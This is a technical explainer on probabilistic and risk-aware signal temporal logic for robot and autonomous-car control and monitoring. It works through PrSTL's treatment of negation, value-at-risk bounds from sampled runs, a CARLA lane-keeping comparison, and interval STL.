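A 95% requirement gives Φ⁻¹(0.95) ≈ 1.645. If the pedestrian's estimated distance is 12 m, the mean of λ is 10 − 12 = −2. With a standard deviation of 1 m, the left side of the constraint is −2 + 1.645 = −0.355, so the predicate is true. With a standard deviation of 1.5 m, it is −2 + 2.467 = 0.467, so the predicate is false. For the same 12 m estimate, the verdict changes from true to false at a standard deviation of about 1.22 m.

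The inequality in step 4 is a second-order cone constraint, which requires the length of a vector to be at most a linear expression. The square root is the length of the vector Σ^(1/2)x. Such constraints are convex, so if two plans satisfy one, every weighted average of them does too. This is because the length of an average of two vectors never exceeds the same average of their lengths. Solvers can reliably find the best solution of a convex problem, but in a non-convex one they may stop at a solution that is better only than nearby ones.

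The argument works only if the factor Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) is not negative, so ε must not exceed 0.5. At 0.5 the factor is zero, and only the mean counts. Above 0.5 the factor is negative, the constraint is no longer convex in general, and more uncertainty makes the predicate easier to satisfy. For example, suppose ε is 0.6, so the probability of being at least 10 m away must exceed 40%, and the estimated distance is 9 m. With a standard deviation of 1 m, that probability is 16%, and the predicate is false. With a worse sensor, whose standard deviation is 5 m, it is 42%, and the predicate is true.

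### When neither a statement nor its negation holds

PrSTL also changes the meaning of "not", so that negating a predicate requires the opposite condition to hold with the same confidence. The negation of "at least 10 m with probability above 95%" is "less than 10 m with probability above 95%". Both are false when neither condition has a probability above 95%.

| Estimate | Standard deviation | Probability of at least 10 m | Predicate | Its negation |
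|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 1 m | 97.7% | true | false |
| 12 m | 1.5 m | 90.9% | false | false |
| 9 m | 1.5 m | 25.2% | false | false |
| 7 m | 1.5 m | 2.3% | false | true |

In classical logic, either a statement or its negation is always true, a principle known as the law of excluded middle. This law does not hold in PrSTL, as Sadigh and Kapoor point out, but a predicate and its negation can never both be true. Both could be true in an earlier version of their paper, *Safe Control under Uncertainty* (Sadigh and Kapoor, 2015), which allowed tolerances up to 1. With a tolerance of 0.6, a distance that is equally likely to be above or below 10 m satisfies both "above 10 m" and "below 10 m". Limiting the tolerance to 0.5 rules this out.

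With a standard deviation of 1.5 m, both statements are false for every estimate between about 7.5 m and 12.5 m. A controller that must make "at least 10 m" true avoids this whole range, which is cautious. A monitor whose alarm sounds only when the negation is true would give no alarm anywhere in the range, even at an estimate of 8 m. In STL, checking that a statement is true is equivalent to checking that its negation is false, so an engineer who moves a working STL monitor to PrSTL has to find out which check it uses.

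Rules of the form "if A, then B", meaning "not A, or B", also behave differently. For example, the rule "if the pedestrian is on the road, the car brakes" might require 95% confidence in each predicate. If the pedestrian is on the road with probability 0.6, the road is clear with probability only 0.4, so "not A" counts as false and the car must brake. This is probably what the engineer wants from a safety rule.

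### How the controller works

Sadigh and Kapoor's controller carries out only the first action of each short plan and then plans again, a scheme called model predictive control. At each time step it does the following:

1. It replaces the equations of motion with a linear approximation around the current state.
2. It updates the distributions of the random parameters with the latest sensor data and puts them into the formula.
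3. It translates the formula into constraints on the planned states, and adds the linear equations of motion and the recent past. The past is needed because part of a requirement such as "eventually within 2 seconds" may already lie behind the robot.
4. It finds the plan with the lowest cost that satisfies all the constraints.
5. It applies the plan's first action, records the new state, and starts again.

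Step 3 is easy for some formulas. If a formula contains only predicates, "and" and "always", every predicate must be true at every relevant time step. With the linear-Gaussian form, each of these conditions is convex, and so is their combination. Sadigh and Kapoor call this part of the logic Convex PrSTL. The time needed to solve such a problem grows roughly as the cube of the number of constraints.

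"Or", "eventually" and "until" break convexity. A car may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of the two paths goes through it. The solver has to choose between the alternatives, so the controller gives each formula two variables, p and q, at each time step, and each can only be 0 or 1. Setting p to 1 forces the formula to be true, and setting q to 1 forces its negation to be true. Both can be 0, because the logic has no excluded middle. For "and", p may be 1 only if every part has p = 1. For "or" and "eventually", p may be 1 if at least one part has p = 1. A predicate with p = 1 has to meet its cone constraint. Problems with such variables are NP-hard, so no known method solves all of them quickly, and the controller adds the variables only for the parts of a formula that need them.

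The car's requirement belongs to the convex part as long as the pedestrian is straight ahead. In two dimensions, the car can keep 10 m away on any side of the pedestrian, so the formula needs an "or".

When the planning horizon is short, an "always" requirement may extend beyond the last planned step, and the controller then assumes that the requirement will hold after that step. A plan can therefore satisfy every constraint and still end in a position from which a collision is unavoidable. The published algorithm also does not specify what to do when no plan satisfies the formula, which becomes more likely as uncertainty grows.

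### The simulated drone and car

Sadigh and Kapoor tested the controller in three simulations. In one, a quadrotor drone takes off, flies to a spot 1 m away along each horizontal axis, and lands, while avoiding a ceiling whose position it has to learn on the way. At each step, simulated sensors label points on a grid around the drone as free or blocked. A Bayesian linear classifier starts with a distribution over all planes that could separate the free points from the blocked ones, and each label rules out the planes that contradict it. A Gaussian approximates the resulting distribution over the plane's weights, so the classifier fits the linear form. The formula requires the drone to be on the free side of the plane with probability above 95% from 0.1 s onward. The controller plans 0.6 s ahead, in 20 steps of 0.03 s.

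The drone's first plan went through the ceiling because the early labels had led the classifier to estimate the ceiling's position as too high. As more labels arrived, the classifier revised its estimate, the controller changed the path, and the drone landed safely. This supports the case for updating the formula during the flight. However, the controller had accepted the first plan because it met the 95% requirement according to the classifier, so a PrSTL formula that evaluates to true is only as reliable as the probability distribution it uses.

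The battery simulation used the same drone with a goal 0.9 m above the ground. If the drone is going to fly higher than 0.1 m within the next 0.3 s, the probability that the logarithm of its battery level is above a minimum must be at least 80%. The uncertainty about the battery grows over time, with a variance of tσ² after t seconds. With σ = 0, the drone climbed to the goal. With σ = 10, it stayed below 0.1 m whenever the probability was under 80%.

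In the third simulation, a car turns right at a red light while another car approaches. The turning car knows the other car's position and heading but has only a normal distribution for its speed, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The formula requires that at every step at least one of four statements be true with a probability of at least 80%: that the other car is at least 0.4 behind, ahead, to the left or to the right. The controller plans 20 steps of 0.1 s. The turning car went first when the controller treated the other car's speed as certain, but waited for the other car to pass when the standard deviation was 0.4.

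Along the other car's direction of travel, an uncertainty of 0.4 in speed becomes an uncertainty of 0.8 in position two seconds ahead. At 80% confidence, this adds 0.84 × 0.8, or about 0.67, to the required gap, which grows from 0.4 to 1.07. The required gap at the present moment stays at 0.4, so the formula requires more room the further ahead the controller plans.

Four alternatives at each of 20 steps give 4²⁰, or about a trillion, combinations. Solvers can rule out most of them without trying each one, and every optimization in the three tests took less than 2 s on a 2.3 GHz processor. But the controller needs a new plan every 0.03 s or 0.1 s, so it may still be too slow to run in real time.

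Sadigh and Kapoor's tests show that the controller becomes more cautious as the variance increases. They don't show how often that caution is enough, because the paper presents single trajectories and does not count collisions over repeated runs. Sadigh and Kapoor chose the distributions for the battery and the other car's speed themselves, and the simple classifier learned the ceiling's distribution from simulated labels. None of the tests used a real camera or a neural network, so missed detections and swapped identities could not occur.

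The right-turn formula also shows a drawback of attaching the probability to each predicate separately. Suppose the other car's position relative to the first car is normally distributed with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 10, so it is equally likely to be on either side. The probability that the two are at least 0.4 apart in the left-right direction is 97%. But "at least 0.4 to the left" and "at least 0.4 to the right" each have a probability of only 48%. If each statement needs a probability of at least 80% to count as true, the "or" of the two is false, even though the cars are very probably far enough apart.

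Sadigh and Kapoor argue that the linear-Gaussian form is "not too restrictive", because approximate methods can replace many other distributions with Gaussian ones. This is reasonable for a distribution with one peak, but the distribution of the distance to a pedestrian who will either wait or cross can have two. Suppose the distance will be 12 m with probability 0.9 and 9 m with probability 0.1. A Gaussian with the same mean (11.7 m) and standard deviation (0.9 m) gives a 97% probability that the distance is at least 10 m. The true probability is 90%, so the approximation passes a 95% requirement that the real distribution fails.

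### Logics that place the probability differently

*Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (Yoo and Belta, 2015) also uses the name PrSTL, but for a different logic. Its drone's position is known, but its targets' positions are uncertain. The drone keeps probabilities for where the targets are and updates them when its camera detects a target or fails to. The logic computes the probability of a formula from the probabilities of its predicates, without first turning each predicate into true or false. "Not" gives 1 minus the probability, "and" and "always" multiply the probabilities of their parts, and "eventually" gives 1 minus the probability that its condition fails at every time step. The controller looks for the path that gives the whole formula the highest probability and does not need a threshold for each predicate.

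Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the parts are independent. One of Yoo and Belta's examples has probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 for detecting a target at five successive steps. "Eventually within three steps" has probability 0.988 from the start and 0.976 from the next step, and their rule multiplies these to get 0.964 for both together. But the two periods share three steps, so they are not independent, and the exact answer is 0.969 if the five detections are independent. The error is small here, but it can be much larger when the detections depend on each other. Yoo and Belta leave such dependence to future work. They tested the logic on simulated surveillance and search missions, where the controller kept only the ten best partial paths at each stage and so could miss the best one overall.

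Tiger and Heintz's logic, ProbSTL, is for monitoring, and it allows the signal itself to be random. Its formulas can refer directly to the output of a filter, including its predictions. For example, a formula can require that the altitude two seconds from now be above 3 m with a probability of at least 99%. A formula can also compare an earlier prediction with the present estimate to check the predictions.

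ProbSTL keeps the ordinary "not". If "the probability is at least 99%" is false, its negation is true, so the law of excluded middle holds again. But the engineer must choose thresholds more carefully. The rule "If the probability that a pedestrian is on the road is at least 95%, brake" does not require braking at a probability of 60%, whereas the version in Sadigh and Kapoor's logic did. To get the same caution, the engineer has to lower the threshold to 5%.

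Chance-constrained temporal logic (C2TL) is closer to Sadigh and Kapoor's approach. It comes from *Safe autonomy under perception uncertainty using chance-constrained temporal logic* (2018), which Sadigh wrote with Jha, Raman and Seshia. Like a PrSTL predicate, a chance constraint requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability. Tumova and colleagues list C2TL, PrSTL and a risk-based version of STL as logics for planning under uncertainty.

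### Predicates on beliefs, and plans that improve them

The risk-based version, Risk STL, gives each predicate a number as well as a verdict by applying a risk measure, a rule that turns a distribution of losses into one number. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (Han, Verhagen and colleagues, 2026) uses Value-at-Risk, which for a 95% requirement is the value that the margin has a 5% probability of falling below. For the pedestrian at an estimated 12 m, this value is 0.355 m with a standard deviation of 1 m and −0.467 m with 1.5 m. These are the numbers from the cone constraint with the sign reversed, and they can go into the robustness column of the STL table, so a planner can maximize the margin as well as meet the requirement.

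Han and colleagues apply these predicates to the system's belief, which consists of the mean and covariance of its estimate. A planner that works with beliefs can therefore choose paths where its sensors work well. Sadigh and Kapoor's controller updates its distributions after each observation, but its planning does not account for the better observations that a different path might give.

Tumova and colleagues illustrate this with a "light-dark" problem, in which a robot's position measurements are accurate in light areas and noisy in dark ones. The robot has to visit two goals while keeping the risk of entering certain regions low. The robustness of the risk predicates increases as the uncertainty shrinks, so the most robust path passes through light areas, even though the formula doesn't require this. In another version, the formula refers directly to the uncertainty. The robot must stay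 in one region until the total variance of its position estimate is below a limit, and must move slowly whenever the variance is above it.

Rodrigues da Silva, Kurtz and Lin (2021), in *Active Perception and Control from PrSTL Specifications*, give a numerical example. The robot's best guess is that it is already at the centre of its target, a square whose sides are 0.25 from the centre. The standard deviation of this estimate is 0.32 in each direction, so the probability that the robot is on the right side of any one boundary is only about 79%. The formula requires 95% for each boundary, so the standard deviation must fall to about 0.15. The robot therefore goes to the light to get a better estimate of its position, then returns. The best guess alone would have satisfied an STL formula at the start.

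Planning over beliefs makes the optimization harder. In step 4 of the derivation, the covariance Σ was known and the solver only had to choose x. If the plan also affects the covariance, the solver must choose Σ too, and the constraint is not convex in Σ because the square root of a variance is a concave function of that variance. Han and colleagues solve this by using the inverse of the covariance, called the precision. A standard deviation is a convex function of the precision, so the constraint is convex again when the tolerance is below 0.5. For linear systems with suitable sensors, they prove that whenever a satisfying plan exists, their method finds the best one. Earlier planners for this problem used gradient-based methods, which could fail to find a plan even when one existed.

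The proof applies to a simplified model of the future. Han and colleagues, like Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues, assume during planning that every future measurement will equal its predicted value. The plan therefore accounts for the expected reduction in uncertainty, but not for measurements that differ from their predictions. In the light-dark problem, a robot that believes it is at the centre of the target plans its trip as if measurements in the light will confirm that belief, although they may show that it is somewhere else.

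## Taking the probability or risk of the whole formula

PrSTL and its relatives add probability to the formula's individual predicates. An engineer can instead keep the formula unchanged, apply the ordinary rules of STL to every possible signal, and then determine how probable the results are. Lindemann and colleagues developed this idea into a general method for measuring risk. Their capacitor, with its 100,000 simulated voltage curves, is an example.

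### Why the logic needs no new operators

Suppose the distance to the pedestrian over the next two seconds can follow one of three paths.

| Probability | Smallest distance | "Always d ≥ 10" | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 m | true | 2 |
| 0.2 | 10.5 m | true | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 8 m | false | −2 |

Each path is a definite signal, so it has a truth value and a robustness value under STL. The requirement is therefore true with probability 0.9, and its robustness is a random variable with three possible values. A formula with nested operators would only require more calculation for each path.

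Taking the probability of the whole formula avoids several problems that arise when each predicate has its own probability. Every path satisfies either a formula or its negation, so the two probabilities add up to 1. In the right-turn example, "far enough to the left or far enough to the right" gets its full probability of 97%, even though neither half is likely enough on its own. Distributions with two peaks need no Gaussian approximation. Dependence between moments in time needs no special treatment, because each path contains all of its moments.

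The method requires a probability law for whole signals, and an exact calculation is rarely possible. If the distance could take 100 values at each of 20 samples, there would be 10⁴⁰ possible signals. Lindemann and colleagues could calculate the result exactly for a delivery robot because only the positions of two obstacles were random. They allowed 33 values for each of the four coordinates, which gives about 1.2 million combinations. In most other cases, engineers run the system or a simulator many times and treat the runs as a sample. They don't have to know the probability law, as long as the runs come from it.

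### When the formula has a probability

A formula has a probability only if the set of outcomes that make it true is measurable, meaning that the probability law assigns the set a number. Some sets are not measurable.

For sampled signals, Lindemann and colleagues prove that the verdict and the robustness of any STL formula are random variables, assuming only that the signal is a stochastic process and that the region where each predicate is true is measurable. The proof follows the table of rules. A predicate depends on the signal's value at one time, which is a random variable by definition. "Not" and "and" preserve measurability. The minimums and maximums in the other rows also preserve it because they are taken over a list of sample times. The list can be infinite, since probability theory allows countably many events to be combined.

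This argument fails for an interval of continuous time, which contains uncountably many moments. For example, suppose an instant between 0 and 1 s is chosen at random. If it belongs to a given set A, the distance drops below 10 m at that instant only. Otherwise, the distance never drops below 10 m. The probability of a drop at any fixed time is zero, so every single-time probability is well defined. But "always d ≥ 10" fails exactly when the chosen instant is in A, so if A is not measurable, the formula has no probability.

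Lindemann and colleagues therefore add conditions in continuous time. All intervals in the formula must be bounded, and "until" must take its closed form, in which the first statement holds from the present moment up to and including the moment the second holds. For robustness, the signal's paths must also be right-continuous with left limits. Such a path can jump, as a distance does when a tracker switches to another pedestrian, but it cannot jump to a value for a single instant and then jump away. Renganathan shows that this solves the problem because the minimum over an interval then equals the minimum over its rational times and its end point, which can be put in a list.

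Lindemann and colleagues state that the true-or-false verdict needs no condition on the paths, but the example of the one-instant drop contradicts this. In their proof, they pick a time at which the minimum occurs and treat it as fixed, although that time can vary between outcomes. The error has little practical effect because models of physical systems usually have regular paths and computers work with samples.

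### Probability, value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

The simplest summary of the results is the satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a run satisfies the formula. It ignores how narrowly runs pass and how badly they fail. Lindemann and colleagues therefore apply a risk measure to the negative of the robustness, so that larger values are worse. A run with a margin of 2 m has a value of −2, and a run that violates the requirement by 0.2 m has a value of 0.2.

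The value-at-risk at level β is the smallest number that the cost stays at or below with probability at least β. If this value is negative, the formula holds in at least a fraction β of runs. The conditional value-at-risk is the average cost in the worst 1 − β of runs. The table shows both measures for three imaginary cars, each of which fails in 1% of runs.

| Car | Margin in 90% of runs | Margin in 9% | Margin in 1% | Value-at-risk at 0.95 | Conditional value-at-risk at 0.95 |
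|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 m | 2 m | −0.2 m | −2 | −1.56 |
| B | 3 m | 0.1 m | −0.2 m | −0.1 | −0.04 |
| C | 3 m | 2 m | −6 m | −2 | −0.4 |

Car B often passes by only 10 cm, so its value-at-risk is much higher than car A's, and a slightly worse road or sensor could make it fail far more often. Car C has the same value-at-risk as car A, although its failures bring it within 4 m of the pedestrian, because value-at-risk doesn't measure how large the costs beyond the threshold are. The conditional value-at-risk includes those costs, but it is still negative for car C because four fifths of the worst 5% of runs have a comfortable margin. An engineer who cares about a failure in one run out of a hundred has to choose a level above 0.99.

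For the capacitor, which must be at or below 1 volt from 2 s onward, Lindemann and colleagues found a value-at-risk of about −0.38 at level 0.9. This means that in at least 90% of cases, the voltage is at least 0.38 volts below the limit. This margin indicates roughly how much error in the model the circuit could tolerate. For example, a capacitor at 0.62 volts after 2 s would still have passed if it had started at 8 volts instead of 5.

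That figure gives little information about the rare failures. The circuit violates the requirement when the resistance exceeds about 1.24, which has a probability of 0.27% under the distribution that Lindemann and colleagues chose. The conditional value-at-risk at level 0.9 is about −0.26, still well on the safe side. The value-at-risk becomes positive only at higher levels, and is about 0.06 at level 0.999.

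The robustness computed from the table of rules can be smaller than the true distance to the nearest violating signal. Lindemann and colleagues show that this can only make the risk look higher if the risk measure is monotone, meaning that making some outcomes worse never lowers the risk. Both measures above and the average are monotone.

Renganathan reports that Bartocci and colleagues studied the distribution and average of robustness in random models in 2015. Lindemann and colleagues later shifted the focus from the average to the tail of the distribution, because it contains the rare, harmful runs.

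### How many runs are enough

With a finite number of runs, an engineer can only estimate the risk. Lindemann and colleagues give a bound that holds for any continuous distribution of costs. For N independent runs, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of runs at or below any given cost differs from the true probability by at most

c = √(ln(2/δ) / 2N).

An upper bound on the value-at-risk at level β is the cost at level β + c in the sample. With 1,000 runs and 99% confidence, c is √(5.298/2000), or about 0.051. For a bound at level 0.85, the engineer sorts the 1,000 costs from lowest to highest and takes the 902nd instead of the 850th. Renganathan gives the same formula for the error in an estimated satisfaction probability, so if 97% of 1,000 runs pass, the true probability is at least about 92%, at the same confidence.

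If β + c is greater than 1, no cost in the sample is high enough to serve as the bound, so the bound is infinite. A finite bound at level 0.999 requires c to be at most 0.001, which takes about 2.65 million runs. At two seconds each, that is 61 days of driving, which is feasible in a simulator but probably not on a test track.

The number is so large partly because the formula covers every level at once. An engineer who fixes the level in advance needs far fewer runs. If the true probability of exceeding some cost were above 0.1%, the chance that 4,603 independent runs all stayed at or below it would be less than 1%. The highest cost in 4,603 runs is therefore an upper bound on the value-at-risk at level 0.999, with the same 99% confidence. Lindemann and colleagues mention such bounds, based on the rank of each cost in the sample, for distributions that are not continuous.

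Conditional value-at-risk is harder to estimate, because a few extreme runs can change it a lot. The bound that Lindemann and colleagues use requires robustness to lie in a known range, and the error grows with the width of that range.

Lindemann and colleagues show what sampling adds to plain STL with a delivery robot that must visit two regions in order and avoid two others, C and D. When the positions of C and D are known, four of the robot's six candidate paths have the same robustness, 0.25, so STL does not distinguish between them. Lindemann and colleagues then made the two positions uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 in each direction, and drew 15,000 samples. At level 0.9, three of the four paths still had a value-at-risk of about −0.25, while the other had −0.075. At level 0.975, only one path was still at −0.25, two had risen to about −0.085, and the last had become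 positive, at 0.086.

### Four lane-keeping controllers

Lindemann and colleagues also used the method to compare four neural networks that steer a car through a double left turn at 20 km/h in the driving simulator CARLA. Two networks learned by imitating an expert controller, one given the car's full state and the other only part of it. The other two learned a control barrier function, which defines a set of safe states that the controller is meant to keep the car in. One of these received the full state, and the other estimated the car's distance from its intended path using images from a dashboard camera.

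Each controller drove the turn 1,000 times, with random starting positions and random steering noise. Lindemann and colleagues scored the runs against five STL requirements:

1. The car always stays within 2.25 m of the path.
2. It does so from 10 s onward.
3. Within the first 5 s, it comes within 1.25 m of the path and stays there for 5 s.
4. After 10 s, whenever it is 1.25 m or more away, it returns within 5 s and stays for 5 s.
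5. Whenever it is that far away, it turns back towards the path within 2 s and keeps that heading for 1 s.

Each cell of the next table gives the share of runs that satisfied the requirement, followed by the upper bound on the value-at-risk at level 0.85. This bound can be at most 1.25, because Lindemann and colleagues counted any larger violation as 1.25.

| Requirement | Imitation, full state | Imitation, partial state | Barrier, full state | Barrier, camera |
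|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Always near the path | 97.5%, −0.17 | 0.5%, 1.25 | 86.3%, 0.14 | 36.4%, 0.58 |
| 2. Near it after 10 s | 97.5%, −0.17 | 0.5%, 1.25 | 100%, −0.94 | 37.7%, 0.56 |
| 3. Settles early | 100%, −0.58 | 42%, 1.25 | 99.8%, −0.16 | 83%, 0.20 |
| 4. Recovers from errors | 70.3%, 0.09 | 2.6%, 1.25 | 97.4%, −0.02 | 0%, 1.25 |
| 5. Turns back | 100%, −0.58 | 24.7%, 1.25 | 100%, −0.47 | 50.3%, 0.43 |

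For the first requirement, the average cost alone would have been misleading. The full-state barrier controller had a lower average cost than the full-state imitation controller (upper bounds of −0.38 and −0.25), but it left the permitted band in 13.7% of runs, compared with 2.5% for the imitation controller. Its cost distribution had a long tail. Results for the second and third requirements show that this tail came from the start of the run, and that the controller never failed after 10 s.

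Neither full-state controller failed the fifth requirement, so the satisfaction probability does not distinguish them. At level 0.9, the imitation controller's bound was lower than the other controller's (−0.54 against −0.44), but at level 0.95 it was higher (−0.13 against −0.32) because its margins were sometimes much smaller than usual. These margins are hard to interpret physically, since the formula compares a distance in metres with an angle in radians.

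The figures for level 0.95 also need caution. With 1,000 runs and 99% confidence, β + c is 0.95 + 0.051, which is just above 1, so the published formula gives no finite bound at that level. A one-sided version of the same inequality has a c of 0.048, which keeps the sum just below 1 and allows a finite bound. The bounds on conditional value-at-risk are of no use here. For the first requirement they range from 1.44 to 2.78, although no cost can exceed 1.25. Lindemann and colleagues call them very conservative and omit them for the other four requirements.

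The study is a good example of how the method handles learned components. Nobody had to model the camera network's errors, because the results already included their effect on the steering and the car's path. With the camera, the barrier controller satisfied the first requirement in 36.4% of runs instead of 86.3%. But the controllers drove the same turn they had trained on, so the numbers may be worse on other roads.

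### Robustness as a process in time

So far, each run has had one robustness value, for a formula evaluated at time 0. A monitor in a moving car evaluates "at least 10 m away for the next two seconds" repeatedly, and each evaluation has its own value. Renganathan's paper treats this sequence of values as a stochastic process. Applying "always" to a process produces a new process, the moving minimum of the first, and applying "eventually" produces the moving maximum. The theory does not yet include "until".

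Renganathan proves that the value for time t is known once the formula's horizon has passed, which for the car is 1.9 s later. If the original signal and the predicates are continuous, the robustness process is continuous too, so the margin never jumps from safe to unsafe. The paper also shows that the probability that a formula is true lies between the probability that its robustness is above zero and the probability that it is at least zero. These bounds are equal unless robustness is exactly zero with positive probability.

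For a few simple processes, this theory replaces sampling with a formula. Suppose the distance is now 12 m and follows a Brownian motion, a continuous random path with independent, normally distributed steps. Its standard deviation after one second is 1 m. The probability of staying at or above 10 m for T seconds is then 2Φ(2/√T) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For 1.9 s, this is about 85%. Exactly half of the paths that violate the requirement are back above 10 m at the end, so the probability of being at or above 10 m at that moment is about 93%.

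Renganathan also studies failures that are too rare to sample. As the noise in a process shrinks, the probability of a violation falls roughly as exp(−I/ε), where ε is the variance of the noise per second. Each path has a score that is higher for less likely paths, and I is the lowest score among paths that break the requirement. For the same Brownian distance, the path with the lowest score falls in a straight line from 12 m to 10 m over the full 1.9 s, so I is 2²/(2 × 1.9), or about 1.05. The method therefore identifies both the most likely way to fail and how fast failures become rarer.

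The exponential differs from the exact probability. With ε = 0.1, it is about 27 in a million, while the exact probability is about 4.5 in a million. The calculation also requires an equation for how the noise drives the signal. Engineers may have one for a drone in gusty wind, but they seldom have one for a neural network's errors.

### Separate risks for separate requirements

A single number for the whole formula can hide which part of it is at risk. If an engineer joins "never hit a pedestrian" and "stay in the lane" with "and", the robustness is the smaller of the two margins and does not reflect that one requirement matters more. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) makes this criticism of temporal-logic methods and proposes keeping the requirements separate. Each rule has its own violation measure, risk measure and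 acceptable level of risk. A ranking of the rules, which may leave some pairs unranked, settles conflicts between them.

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches pedestrians on a pavement 25 m ahead. It can keep its speed, slow down gently, brake hard to a stop, or keep its speed and move 1 m out of its lane. The violation of the collision rule equals the square of the speed at impact. Slowing down makes some pedestrians think the car is giving way, so they step out.

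| Plan | Probability of a collision | Squared speed at impact | Average violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| brake hard | 0 | none | 0 |
| move out of the lane | 0 | none | 0 |

If the engineer uses value-at-risk at a level of 0.999 or below and accepts no violation at that level, keeping speed is the best plan, because it breaks no other rule. This is the same as accepting a collision probability of 0.1%. At any higher level, only hard braking and moving out of the lane are acceptable, and the choice between them depends on how much lane deviation the engineer allows. Slowing down gently can also be the best plan if the engineer judges by the worst case and accepts a squared impact speed of 175 but not 225.

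Wongpiromsarn chose the probabilities in this example rather than measuring them, but two engineers with the same simulator and the same runs could still prefer different plans if they used different risk measures. A rulebook shows which risk measure applies to each rule, whereas a single risk number for a joint formula applies one measure to everything. However, someone has to set and justify a risk measure, a threshold and a rank for every rule in the rulebook.

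### Scoring a run without the true distance

The main objection to taking the risk of the whole formula is that each run should be scored on the true distance to the pedestrian, which is not always available. Simulators and instrumented test tracks can supply it, and people can label other recordings afterwards, but a car in ordinary traffic has only its own estimates. If the engineer scores runs on those, the result is the risk calculated from the estimated distances, which may differ from the risk calculated from the true ones.

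One reply is that the method is for use before a car reaches the road. In the CARLA study, for example, Lindemann and colleagues measured the distance from the path using the car's actual position in the simulator, so the camera's estimate affected the steering but not the score. This reply is sound for comparing controllers or deciding whether to release one, but the risk carries over to the road only if the simulated pedestrians, lighting and camera images resemble the real ones closely enough. Knowing that 1% of runs fail is also not enough to predict whether a car's current run will fail.

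Another approach is to treat the true distance as random, given what the sensors have recorded. Lindemann, Matni and Pappas (2022), in *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes*, start from this idea, using a stochastic process to describe the possible situations around a car with noisy sensors and the probability of each. The car could then sample thousands of possible distance paths that fit its images, score each one with STL, and report the share that pass. This method works while the car is driving, and its result applies to the current run.

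However, this approach requires a correct distribution for whole paths, which most learned sensors do not supply. Suppose all 20 estimates are 12 m, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 m, and the car has no other information about the distance. By the same calculation as for the false alarms at 12 m, the probability that the pedestrian was always at least 10 m away is 63% if the errors are independent and 98% if all 20 estimates share one error. A network that reports "12 m, give or take 1 m" for each image does not indicate which case applies.

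Renganathan's theory offers a partial way around the problem, with a bound on how much the satisfaction probability can change when one process replaces another. For the car's requirement, choose some error size η. The satisfaction probabilities of the true and the estimated distances differ by at most the sum of two terms:

- the probability that the computed robustness is within η of zero
- the probability that the estimate is wrong by more than η at some point in the run.

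Suppose the computed robustness is between −0.3 and 0.3 m in 4% of runs, and the largest error in a run exceeds 0.3 m in 1% of runs. If 97% of runs pass according to the estimates, then at least 92% pass according to the true distances. The theorem assumes continuous signals, but the same argument works for 20 samples, because the rules of STL never enlarge an error.

The car's own records are enough to estimate the 4%. Estimating the 1% still requires true distances, at least for a representative set of runs. It concerns the largest error in each run rather than the typical error in each image. Methods such as conformal prediction are designed to obtain this kind of bound from held-out data. The bound becomes useless if the sensor sometimes tracks the wrong pedestrian, since the error is then many metres. If this happens in 10% of runs, the satisfaction probability could be wrong by 10 percentage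 points or more, however accurate the other estimates are.

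## Bounding the signal and allowing an undecided verdict

An engineer may know which paths a pedestrian could take without knowing how probable each one is. If every distance estimate is within 1 m of the truth, the true distances lie in a band 2 m wide, and a monitor can check all the signals in that band together. If they all satisfy the requirement, or all violate it, so does the real signal. If some satisfy it and others don't, the monitor returns "undecided".

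Bounding the signal takes far less information than calculating a probability. When all 20 estimates were 12 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, the probability that the car had kept its distance was 63% or 98%, depending on how the errors were related. If each error is instead known to be at most 1 m, the same estimates prove that the pedestrian was never nearer than 11 m at any sample, even if all 20 errors were in the same direction. An undecided verdict is also useful, because a driver or controller who knows that the data are insufficient can slow down or wait for a better view. However, someone has to supply the set of possible signals, and a larger set leaves more requirements undecided.

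### Interval STL

Early versions of this idea dealt with particular sources of uncertainty. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, considered signals that are still too short to decide a formula. *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) started from sets that enclose all the states a simulated system could be in, given numerical errors and uncertain parameters. Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions*, gave a general form, interval STL, which replaces every number in the robustness column of the STL table with an interval:

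- A predicate gets an interval that contains every value μ can take at that time.
- "Not" turns the interval [a, b] into [−b, −a].
- The minimum of several intervals runs from their smallest lower end to their smallest upper end.
- The maximum runs from their largest lower end to their largest upper end.

The formula is true if the lower end of the final interval is at least zero, false if the upper end is below zero, and undecided otherwise. Baird and colleagues prove that the final interval contains the robustness of every signal inside the given intervals, so a verdict of true or false is always correct if the given intervals contain the actual signal.

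Suppose the pedestrian's distance is between 11 and 13 m at 19 of the 20 samples, and between 9.5 and 12 m at the other. The predicate d − 10 then has the interval [1, 3] at 19 samples and [−0.5, 2] at one. "Always" takes the minimum, which has the interval [−0.5, 2], so the verdict is undecided. If a better image put the distance at that one sample between 10.2 and 12 m, the result would be [0.2, 2] and the requirement would be true. If it put the distance between 9.2 and 9.8 m, the result would be [−0.8, −0.2] and the requirement would be false, however uncertain the other 19 distances were.

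The same rules apply to samples that have not arrived yet. If the first five distances are between 11 and 13 m and the other 15 could be any value from zero up, the robustness is between −10 and 3. The interval can only shrink as samples come in.

Interval STL takes little computation because it does little more than evaluate the formula twice, once for each end of the interval. Baird and colleagues tested it on a recorded flight of a miniature blimp, with margins of 2 cm on each position coordinate and 7.5 cm/s on each velocity coordinate. Each time step took 0.0073 s, compared with 0.0035 s for plain STL.

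### When two intervals describe the same quantity

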